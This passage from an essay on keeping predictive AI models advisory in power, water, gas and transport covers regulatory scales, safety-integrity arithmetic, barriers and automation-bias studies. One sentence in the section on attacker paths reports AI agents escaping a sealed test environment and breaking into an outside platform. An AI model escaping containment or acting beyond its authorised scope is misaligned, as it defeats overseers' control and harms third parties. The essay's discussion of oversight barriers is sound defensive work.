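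The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes five "notional" levels of AI use. Level 0 has no AI, and Level 1 gives people insight that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At Level 2, an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one. At Level 3, the machine decides and operates under human supervision, and at Level 4 it does so without supervision. Levels 1 and 2 are both advice, though they differ in what is at stake, and control begins at Level 3. A flag on the transformer for a plant's offices would probably be Level 1, and a flag on the one that feeds the reactor's cooling pumps would probably be Level 2.

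The NRC also separates automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system is automation because it acts when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers set in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Suppose the invented utility connected its scores to the load controls, with a fixed rule to cut load by 20% at a score of 0.70. The system would fit neither description, because training would determine when it acts and engineers would have chosen what it does, but it would still be a control system. The mixture matters mainly for testing, because engineers can check the 20% rule against a specification but the learned trigger only against past cases.

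The 2023 levels are still the relevant ones for a nuclear plant. The NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, published in September 2025, concerns the agency's own use of AI. The NRC also reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and, in an assessment published in October 2024, found them generally sufficient for AI in the industry. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) page explains that the agency began calling the same technologies "super intelligence" after an executive order of September 2026, so the new name does not indicate a system's level.

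The European aviation regulator, EASA, draws the line between advice and control one level lower than the NRC does. In EASA's September 2026 wording, Level 0 automates information with no link to decisions, Level 1 supports a person's analysis or decisions, and Level 2 involves cooperation or collaboration between people and AI. Earlier EASA guidance describes Level 2 systems as taking decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, for which the EASA guidance allows the human user to be remote or absent. "Level 2" therefore means advice on the NRC's scale but can mean control on EASA's, so a utility offered a "Level 2" product should ask which scale the supplier is using.

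EASA's proposed specifications for trustworthy AI cover Level 1 assistance on the agency's scale as well as Level 2, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, so advisory systems would not be exempt from regulation.

A level of automation describes who acts, but it is a poor guide to how well people will perform. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber, a critic of such models, that the models' predictions often fail to match what operators do in complex systems. Bye instead draws the line at the control loop, which he defines as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, including the operators. By this definition, advice to a control-room operator is inside the loop, while advice to a maintenance engineer, who has more time to analyse it, is outside. The transformer model has uses on both sides, because planners order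 inspections from the monthly list and operators may lower the load after an engineer's review. A person decides in both cases, but the second use deserves stricter checks.

### Four conditions for real advice

Four conditions test whether a person can really judge and refuse a system's output:

- The person has time to judge the output before having to act on it.
- The person has information that the model did not use.
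- The person has authority to refuse.
- If the person does nothing, the output has no effect.

The time available to assess each recommendation can be calculated. An operator who receives 40 recommendations an hour has at most 90 seconds for each, even with no other work. The invented utility's planners receive about one flag a week and have two working days to respond. The calculation should include the time needed to find other evidence, which may be much longer than the time needed to read the recommendation.

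CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against independent sources, including vibration, temperature and voltage sensors and their own senses. If the AI flags a transformer, staff could take a new oil sample or send a crew with a thermal camera. Bye asks more generally whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

Operators can have formal authority to refuse advice but find it hard to use in practice. If accepting takes one click and refusing takes a form and a call to a manager, a busy operator will accept. The transformer statement has a mild version of this fault because planners must record a reason for declining a flag but not for acting on one. Requiring a one-line reason in both cases would fix it. The number of refusals alone is weak evidence of whether staff can reject bad advice, because a person who never refuses may have received only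 good advice. A better test is to include some wrong recommendations in a simulator exercise and see whether staff reject them, as experiments on automation bias do. Bye suggests randomly mixing bad advice with good to keep operators active, which he calls a wild idea. This would be hard to justify on live equipment because operators would follow some of the bad advice.

The last condition covers only effects of the model's output. A failing transformer may explode if nobody acts, but it would have done so without the model. A work-order system that cancels an inspection when the planner doesn't answer within ten days breaks the condition, even though it moves no equipment.

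An engineer can tell from the drawings whether anything happens when the operator does nothing. The other conditions depend on staffing, training and habit, so they can stop being met even if the software stays the same. For example, a utility that halves its control-room staff may turn advice into something closer to control.

Some systems do nothing unless a person acts, but fail one of the other conditions for being advisory. They are not control systems as defined, because a person formally decides, but they are not advisory either, because that person cannot judge the advice. It is sensible to require the same evidence for them as for control systems, since the model's errors will reach the equipment about as often as if nobody were there.

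### The medical test of independent review

American law has applied a similar test to medical software since 2016. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device. To qualify, it must, among other requirements, let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that doesn't qualify is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

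Under the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the software or its labelling should explain its inputs, logic and evidence in plain language. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. This closely matches the time condition. The revision also relaxed an earlier rule against software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets the other criteria. That seems right for infrastructure too, since one explained suggestion is easier to judge in an hour than five unexplained options in a minute.

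The medical test is stricter than the four conditions because it requires an explanation. But it is also weaker, because a clinician who reviews the basis of a recommendation may see only the data the software used, so a faulty reading would distort both the recommendation and the review. Separately, software that analyses medical images, or signals from devices that measure the patient, does not qualify for the exemption from device regulation, however well a clinician can review it. A transformer model that reads sensors would probably fail a literal translation of that rule, although it plainly gives advice. The medical test determines which software may be exempt from regulation, so passing or failing it does not settle who controls the outcome.

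### A veto, a forecast and a collision warning

The table applies the four conditions to the transformer list and to three harder cases.

| System | Time to judge | Independent information | Authority to refuse | No effect if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly transformer list | Yes | Yes, from an inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Set-point with a 60-second veto | Seldom | Sometimes | Yes | No |
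| Forecast that feeds automatic dispatch | No | Sometimes | Only to override it | No |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance advisory | No | Seldom | Very little | Yes |

A set-point is the value that a controller tries to maintain, such as the pressure in a gas main. Suppose a model proposes a new set-point 100 times a day, and software applies each one unless the operator rejects it within 60 seconds. If 1% of the proposals are harmful and the operator misses 5% of all proposals, about 18 harmful changes a year take effect, even if the operator rejects every harmful proposal they see. If the software waited for approval instead, it would apply none of these 18, but it would also fail to apply about 1,800 useful changes. A company may reasonably prefer to apply changes by default if the useful ones are valuable and the harmful ones mild, but it should then call the arrangement control and test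 it as such. A longer window would reduce the misses, but the software would still apply every proposal the operator missed.

The veto is level 6 on the ten-level scale, and Level 3 on the NRC's scale if the set-point can affect safety. Its place on EASA's scale is less clear, because Level 2 allows automatic decisions under oversight, while Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on aviation training, describes Level 3A as AI decisions or actions that people can override.

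A forecast can be part of a control system, even though it does not look like a recommendation. Suppose a model predicts that a region will need 60,000 megawatts in the next few minutes, and dispatch software uses the figure to set the output of power stations. If the forecast is 1% too low, the stations are instructed to produce 600 megawatts too little, roughly the output of a large gas-fired unit, without anyone having decided on that instruction. The forecast's supplier may honestly describe it as analysis, the second of the four stages, but the chain from the forecast to the power stations is a control system. To classify an output, an engineer therefore has to follow it to the last piece of software that uses it.

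Automatic dispatch is acceptable, and having a person approve every forecast would add delay and perhaps little else. The protection comes from reserve power stations and frequency controls, which respond to the actual shortage rather than to the forecast. Bye calls the general approach confinement. Engineers limit a system's inputs and outputs so that they can test it for its intended use, and they add guardrails in case it fails.

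Collision avoidance is the hardest case because the system is wired only to give advice. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on an airliner exchanges signals with the equipment on nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on course to collide, their units coordinate so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. Pilots have about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, and in the original design only they can carry it out.

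On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled some of his equipment. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who could not see the advisories and repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, and all 71 people on board died.

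Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the TCAS advisory. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. The crew had authority to refuse the advisory but lacked the time and information to use that authority well. Another aircraft's height is hard to judge from its lights at night. Refusing was also more dangerous than refusing advice that affects only one machine, because the Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev climbed.

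In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a collision-avoidance advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This rightly removed most of the pilots' authority to refuse. Airbus later introduced an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself. That mode counts as control on every scale of automation, yet it removes little real choice, because pilots already had to obey within seconds. When several people must act together in less time than they need to judge a warning, the authority to refuse it can cause an accident. Such a warning needs the same evidence and testing as a safety system from the start.

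### When a response counts as a layer of protection

TCAS also shows that advice can be part of a safety function, as it is in process plants when a safety analysis relies on an operator's response. The international standard for these plants, IEC 61511, treats protection as a series of layers, such as the ordinary controls, an alarm with an operator's response, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Analysts estimate how often a dangerous event would begin, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent layer fails when needed. They often use a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, provided that the alarm is clear, the action is simple and there is enough time, commonly at least ten minutes.

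An analyst can apply the same method to one of the invented utility's transformers that stands beside an occupied building. The transformer fails once in 100 years on average, and despite the relays and fire walls, 1 failure in 100 becomes a fire that endangers people, which gives one dangerous fire in 10,000 years. The company's limit is one in 100,000 years, so the analyst needs another tenfold reduction and enters 0.1 for "engineers respond to the model's flag".

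The figure is far too optimistic. The model flags 80% of failures, and an inspection averts only 30% of those, so the response works in 24% of cases and fails in 76%. That gives one dangerous fire in about 13,000 years. Even if engineers removed every flagged transformer in time, the response would still fail in the 20% of cases without a flag, giving one fire in 50,000 years. Training the engineers cannot raise the layer's success rate above the model's 80% detection rate.

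By entering the response in the calculation, the analyst made the advice safety-related. The wiring is unchanged and all four conditions may still hold, but the company may now leave out a second fire wall because it expects people to act on a flag. That amounts to taking safety credit for the advice, which the transformer statement does not allow. The sensors, the model, the screen, the written procedure and the staff's training are now parts of a protection layer. The company must test them, keep records and treat retraining the model as a change to a safeguard. The layer must also be independent, because if a failed sensor starts the dangerous event and also feeds the model, the alarm fails when people need it.

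Bye would ask of any design how far its safety claims rest on the AI itself. If they rest entirely on parallel conventional systems, the AI can be useful without being especially reliable. He notes that AI engineers may be content with answers that are correct 94% of the time, while nuclear process control requires failure rates on the order of one in a million. The transformer model stays out of the safety analysis as long as the relays and fire walls meet the limit without it. Whether a law would classify a model as a safety component is a separate matter.

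### Barriers that keep a system advisory

CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish passive AI, whose recommendations can go through the company's existing process for approving changes, from active AI that directly influences control. Technical barriers can stop a passive system from becoming an active one. In the agencies' example, a predictive maintenance system has read-only access to data from the OT network. The historian rejects any attempt by the model's account to write data.

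Read-only access depends on correct permissions, which someone may change. A stronger arrangement disconnects the model from the OT network. The OT side pushes out copies of the data, for example every night, and the model works from those. The agencies prefer this because an attacker who takes over the model then has no permanent route back to the equipment. For data going to business networks, they also recommend one-way transfer and a staging area with an audit record. The strictest form of one-way transfer uses a device with a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no command can physically travel back.

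The advice still has to reach the people who use it. A planner can read the monthly list on an office computer, but a control-room operator needs to see a flag quickly. CISA and ASD's ACSC would ideally put the tools that monitor an AI system's performance on the operators' existing screens, which requires a path back towards the OT network. A separate screen is safer. If the company wants a shared one, the display software should be able to show the flag but not send commands on the model's behalf.

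Giving the model separate credentials reveals any remaining ways it can affect equipment. The agencies want logs to distinguish the AI from people and ordinary machines. If the model shares an engineer's account, an investigator cannot tell whether the engineer or the software changed a setting. The model's account should also have no right to approve work orders, because an approved order can lead a crew to switch equipment without anyone having judged the model's prediction.

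These barriers do not constrain a model built into a controller, where it has direct access to the actuators and may need an internet connection. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to demand details of built-in AI features in the contract, ask whether the product can work without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and keep control over when the features can be disabled. They also recommend a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation for any process that uses AI.

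A utility can check the barriers between the model and its controllers on a test copy of the network. Engineers try to write to a controller from the model's account, then replace the model's scores with absurd values and watch what changes. If any set-point or breaker changes before a person acts, some software is using the scores automatically. Engineers should repeat the test after every software update, because an update may add a connection that looks like a minor convenience.

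If all this fails, the transformer's independent relays still limit the harm. But if an engineer uses the model's scores to choose new relay settings, the relays become less independent of the model, even though no cable connects them. The transformer statement therefore forbids anyone to alter a relay because of a score.

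## The argument for advice as the default

Keeping a model away from the controls costs money, and the utility gives up whatever the model could have achieved by acting on its own. The case for accepting that cost has five premises:

1. Nobody can show that the model's dangerous errors are rare enough for it to control equipment.
2. A wrong control action can spread before anyone notices it.
3. A model that can write to controllers opens a path for attackers.
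4. A person must answer for safety.
5. There is usually time for a person to decide.

The conclusion is that a predictive model in power, water, gas or transport should advise people unless its owner has evidence to justify letting it control equipment for a particular use. The argument also depends on the person who decides catching a useful share of the model's errors, an assumption missing from the list.

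### Seventy-five years without a miss

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, gives a sense of what "rare enough" means. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only occasionally, the level depends on the probability that it fails on demand (when it has to act). SIL 2 requires a probability below 1 in 100, and SIL 3 below 1 in 1,000.

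Suppose a much better version of the invented model were to switch off failing transformers by itself. Every developing failure is then a demand. If the model misses each one with probability p, the chance that it gets through n failures without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100, the utility needs a run of successes so long that a model with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 100 would achieve it only 5% of the time:

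0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

The same calculation gives approximate figures for the other levels.

| Level | Failure probability must be below | Transformer failures caught in a row | Years at 4 failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 28 | 7 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 298 | 75 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,994 | 749 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7,489 |

In practice the wait would probably be longer, because a single miss raises the requirement for SIL 2 to 473 failures, or 118 years. Even a model with a miss rate of 1 in 200, half the SIL 2 limit, has only a 22% chance of catching 298 failures in a row. If the asset scope covers two of the four yearly failures, all the periods double. The existing model, which misses one failure in five, would not even reach SIL 1.

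Utilities could pool their evidence. A hundred utilities of the same size would see 400 failures a year and reach 298 in nine months. But the count is valid only if they all run the same version of the model, if their failures resemble the ones it will face later, and if somebody notices every miss. Models often lose accuracy at new sites, so a pooled figure may be wrong for any one site. Retraining also restarts the count. If the supplier retrains once a year, the hundred utilities could support a SIL 2 claim for each version shortly before its replacement, but they could never support a SIL 3 claim, which would take seven and a half years.

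A more serious objection is that the calculation covers only missed failures. A model in control can also do harm by switching off a healthy transformer, and evidence about that error builds up about 1,200 times as fast, because the fleet has 4,796 healthy unit-months a year. The owner can observe 2,994 of them in seven and a half months. A model that adjusts a pump 100 times a day makes 2,994 decisions in a month. These decisions are not independent, since thirty days of mild weather provide hardly any evidence about a storm. But for frequent actions in ordinary conditions, an owner may well be able to show that dangerous errors are rare. The first premise is therefore too broad, though it holds for rare events, which most protection systems are designed to handle.

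### What simulation and design evidence can add

A simulator can produce 2,994 failures in an afternoon, but only from faults that engineers know how to model. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting with simple tests on dedicated equipment, moving to realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then testing in live operation.

Suppose 95% of real failures resemble the simulated ones, and the model catches all of these. To stay below 1 miss in 100 overall, it must miss fewer than one in five of the remaining, unusual failures. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to catch about 14 unusual failures in a row. The utility sees one every five years, so this would take 70 years instead of 75.

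Simulation helps much more if unusual failures are rarer than that. If they make up less than 1 in 100 of all failures, the model could miss every one of them and still meet the limit. Utilities can estimate that share from old failure reports, including those from other countries and from before the model existed. 298 representative reports are enough if the simulator can reproduce every failure in them. Many reports may lack the detail needed to check this, but combining a good simulator with a large archive is probably the most promising way to shorten the 75 years.

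Engineers do not wait for hundreds of demands before they trust a new relay either, because they can calculate how often its parts will fail. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of workshop slides, covers this calculation for a typical safety function in the process industry. In its simplest form, for a part that engineers test at regular intervals, it is

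average probability of failure on demand = λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden faults and T is the time between tests. A sensor that develops one such fault per million hours, tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), has a failure probability of 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. The slides also consider imperfect tests and common causes, where one event disables several parts. These can change the result a lot. If the sensor's yearly test finds only 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden for a service life of 20 years, the probability rises to 0.0127, and the sensor drops to SIL 1.

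The calculation works because hardware fails more or less at random, and manufacturers have failure data for thousands of identical parts. A trained model doesn't wear out. It gives the same wrong answer whenever the same record comes up, so it has no λ to look up, and a second copy would fail on the same records. For ordinary software, IEC 61508 relies on how engineers specify, write and check it. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* covers requirements for work processes, some of which depend on the SIL, alongside the failure calculation. Such requirements are harder to apply to a trained model, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows.

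Design evidence is most useful for the software around the model. Suppose a limiter lets the model lower a transformer's load by at most 20%, or remove at most one transformer at a time. Engineers can test the limiter with ordinary methods, and the safety claim then depends partly on the limiter. It limits the harm from a wrong action but does not help when the model misses a failure.

### How a wrong action spreads

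CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also warn that tighter coupling between actions makes cascading failures more likely.

An hourly version of the transformer model that can remove units from service shows how this could happen. On a hot afternoon it wrongly removes one transformer. The neighbouring transformers take over its load, their oil heats up and their scores rise, so the model removes one of them too, which puts more load on the rest. Every removal after the first is a reasonable response to the readings, so an engineer who checked the decisions one by one would find little wrong with most of them. In an advisory system, the chain would stop at the first flag, because the neighbours heat up only if somebody switches the flagged transformer off.

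Conventional automation can also cause cascading failures. Relays have done so in several large blackouts, and engineers responded by changing the settings and delays, not by replacing relays with people. A limiter could similarly restrict a model by allowing one removal and then enforcing a day's wait, which would restore the time to notice a mistake. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest comparable measures where AI updates control logic, including safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors that bring a person in.

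The danger of spreading is therefore a strong argument against unlimited control, but a much weaker one against letting a model take one small, reversible action at a time. Some single actions are still serious, such as removing the transformer that supplies a hospital. A limit of one action at a time would also restrict the model when several transformers really were failing.

### A path for attackers

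The best support for the security premise comes from infrastructure companies' experience of connecting their equipment to networks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the connections let operators monitor and run systems remotely but also gave attackers new ways in. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the same pattern is repeating with AI and that the stakes are higher. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that state-backed attackers are already mapping physical control loops. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

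However, attackers can cause outages without a model. In December 2015, they cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the operators' remote access. An advisory model is also vulnerable, since an attacker who falsifies its data can hide a failing transformer from the planners.

Write access gives attackers another route. It also rules out a one-way link, the strongest barrier, because a model in control has to send commands back into the OT network. An attacker may not need to break into the controller, because false sensor readings could lead the model to issue a harmful command. Write access also brings legal duties. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), any system with access to the computers that run the North American grid must meet strict rules on access, changes and vulnerability checks. A power company may struggle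 to meet these rules if it updates its model often.

Giving AI agents write access is risky even without an attacker, because agents choose their own steps towards a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, according to SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*. A utility should therefore not rely on instructions to keep an agent within its authorised scope.

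### Who answers, and how much time they have

"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," CISA and ASD's ACSC write, but in many companies it is unclear which humans are responsible. A participant at a CSET workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives toss around. If a named person has to approve each action, at least someone is responsible for that decision. Companies have a legal reason to care who is responsible, because grid operators and generators can face penalties for unintentional as well as intentional breaches of reliability standards. According to the Mondaq article, it is an open question whether a breach caused by an AI system's decision brings the same exposure as one caused by a person's.

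A person can be accountable for a system without approving everything it does. The engineer who chooses a relay's settings is responsible for them, even though nobody approves each trip. That engineer can rely on a specification and test results. An engineer who signed for a learned controller would need evidence about its errors that takes 75 years to collect, or would have to accept responsibility for an unknown risk. The need for an accountable person therefore supports advice almost entirely because this evidence is lacking, and would be a much weaker reason if it existed.

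Time is rarely a problem for maintenance decisions, such as how planners respond to a flag. Control rooms are under more time pressure, but ERCOT still describes machine learning there as decision support that gives operators recommendations so they can decide faster.

Some events happen too fast for any person to respond. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, an article from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, summarises May 2026 industry guidance on data centres, cryptocurrency mines and other very large users of electricity. Their demand can change rapidly, drop suddenly or oscillate, which can limit operators' ability to respond in real time.

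Events that are too fast for people to handle need automation, but not necessarily a trained model. Relays and frequency controls already follow fixed rules and act within seconds or less. AI may also be too slow, and CISA and ASD's ACSC cite latency and safety as their two reasons for limiting AI's active control. Speed is an argument for a trained controller only where an event is both too fast for people and too complicated for fixed rules. Deciding when to inspect a transformer is not such a case, but balancing a grid with many data centres may turn out to be one.

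### Who holds the default

The December 2025 joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC states the default most explicitly, telling owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". It warns more strongly about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". For AI in general, it says only that it "may not be reliable enough" to make critical decisions independently.

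The guidance uses the word "limit", which is weaker than "prohibit", and includes advice for companies that do give AI active control. It is voluntary and sets no failure rate at which a model would qualify for control, so an owner who wanted to overturn the default would have to propose one.

NERC, which sets the mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, took a similar position in a November 2024 white paper that gives the operator the final input. Its later work points towards a more graduated approach. In August 2026, EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, announced a project to develop a common risk framework with levels of autonomy and tiers of use (EPRI, 2026). NERC is a founding member, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Once finished, such a framework could replace the single default with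 a different burden of proof for each tier.

Binding rules will probably take longer. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC, in a roadmap for its security standards, found the operating environment changing faster than the standards. According to the Mondaq article, no US state's utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. The article advises power generators to keep a person in the loop for safety-critical decisions. In the nuclear sector, the NRC's five levels of AI use classify systems but do not set a rule in favour of advice.

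A commentator on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, goes further than any of these bodies and argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main transmission grid. The commentator reasons that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure that a problem won't return in a slightly different form after a fix. No amount of testing could lift such a ban. The argument is less convincing for a small predictive model whose version doesn't change, because engineers can rerun a record and check whether the answer has changed, although this tests only that record and others like it.

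### The case for letting models act

Supporters of control can point out that nobody holds human operators to the same standard of proof. Safety analysts usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm will fail 1 time in 10, without first watching the operator handle 28 emergencies in a row. A model that replaces this response should face the same limit, which takes 7 years of transformer failures to demonstrate rather than 75.

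This objection is largely right. SIL 2 is a sensible requirement for a model that replaces a relay, but it is too strict for one that replaces an overworked operator. The scale of a possible failure is still reason to ask somewhat more of the model than of the operator. One operator's mistake usually affects one control room on one shift, while every site that runs the same model has the same weakness and may encounter it in the same heatwave.

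Failing to act also does harm, sometimes more than a wrong action. Before the blackout of August 2003, which left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that their network was in trouble. The official investigation concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the cascade. An automatic system with working data might have made that cut in time. The case supports AI less clearly, because a trained model can also fail without warning, as the alarm software did. A fixed rule could also cut demand when voltage falls too low, without a model.

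Staffing is a more lasting problem for the default. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is expected to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. They present this as an expectation, not a measured fall in control-room staff. If they are right, fewer people will have to judge more recommendations each year. Small companies may struggle first, since CSET's workshop found large differences in money, talent and staff between infrastructure providers.

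RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes that governments and employers pay for training places, give experienced workers incentives to stay, document procedures, and keep a reserve of people who requalify periodically and take part in drills. As a warning, RAND cites COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still use. When 24 million people lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments running.

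RAND accepts that such a reserve is inefficient and that markets are unlikely to provide it. The cost of the reserve should count as part of the cost of advice, because operators who can no longer run the equipment without the model are poorly placed to refuse its recommendations. But an automated utility would need many of the same people in case its system failed, so only part of the cost is specific to advice.

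The cost of waiting for a person's decision is easier to estimate. Suppose the invented utility considers automatically removing every transformer that scores 0.90 or higher. At that threshold, the model gives about 2 real alerts and 9.6 false ones a year. A removal costs $400,000 and a failure $4 million, so automatic removal would save money on average. If a planner takes two days to decide, and failures are spread evenly over the 30 days after an alert, 2/30 of the real alerts will end in failure before the decision, or about 0.13 failures a year. Each costs $3.6 million more than a removal, so waiting costs about $480,000 a year.

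The false alerts would lead to $3.84 million of unnecessary removals. The delay for the planner's review costs the utility $480,000 a year, so the review is worthwhile if it prevents more than one in eight of those removals without rejecting any real alert. If the planner approves everything, the utility pays for the delay without any benefit.

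## Whether people catch wrong advice

The case for advice as the default assumes that people catch a useful share of a model's errors. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated tool over other evidence, whether or not the tool flags a problem. It leads to commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice, such as switching off a healthy transformer because the model flagged it, and omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the tool did not report it. Reviewing the flags carefully prevents only commission errors, because a failing transformer that the model missed is not among them.

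### A flight simulator with an unreliable aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the participant had to press the right button. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

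Half the participants had an aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events, and for another six its instruction contradicted the gauges or the map. The participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
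| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided group missed almost none of the six unannounced events, so these were not hard to notice. The aided group missed them because it had come to rely on the announcements.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. According to the 1999 abstract, unaided participants outperformed those with the aid, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided participants did better. They gave about 11.2 more correct responses than unaided participants where the aid was right and about 6.2 fewer where it was wrong. The aid therefore did more good than harm if every event mattered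 equally. Participants would have been better off without it if an error on one of those 12 events had been more than 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one. In a power network, a model is most likely to fail on unusual faults, and these may well be the more serious ones.

A person who relies on a tool is not an independent second check on it, so a safety calculation that multiplies their two miss rates will be far too optimistic. In the same experiment, the aid missed 6 events in 100, and unaided people missed 3% of those. If the misses were independent, the aid and the person together would miss 0.18 events in 100. They actually missed 2.44, nearly 14 times as many.

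The participants rejected 35% of the wrong instructions. At the invented utility, reviewing automatic removals pays for itself if the planner catches one in eight of the wrong ones, so a planner no better than these students could still save the company money, as long as the planner rejected no real alerts. The same review would be a weak safety measure. If one recommendation in 100 were dangerous, rejecting 35% of the dangerous ones would still leave 0.65 in 100. The planner would have to catch 90% to reduce the danger tenfold.

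Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). They answered the questionnaire after the tasks, so how they had used the aid may have partly caused the feeling. The correlations are still a reason to be wary of an arrangement in which a person signs for each decision but regards it as the model's.

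### From students to trained operators

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental evidence and found complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of the automation, in both experts and novices. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention, and simple practice does not remove it. A control-room operator dealing with several problems at once is therefore more prone to complacency than a planner with two days to consider one flag.

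The degree of automation may also matter. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within experiments, higher degrees tended to go with better performance while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

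Six of the experiments compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The correlations were stronger in these experiments, at 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that operators who receive a risk score will cope better with a breakdown than those who receive a recommended action. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, and the correlations measure how consistently performance fell, not how much it fell.

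Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that 14 of the 18 experiments used students. In the other four, the correlations for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1, which average about zero. Only one of these four, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened when people had to take over, and it found no relationship. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. More automation did not change routine performance or workload, but it made operators more aware of the plant's condition. They give no result for a breakdown.

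In a later paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators, quite possibly in the same experiment, and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that results from students may not carry over to a nuclear plant, but their findings on routine work do not establish that trained operators catch wrong advice.

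A broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, most of them unrelated to infrastructure. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI outperformed people.

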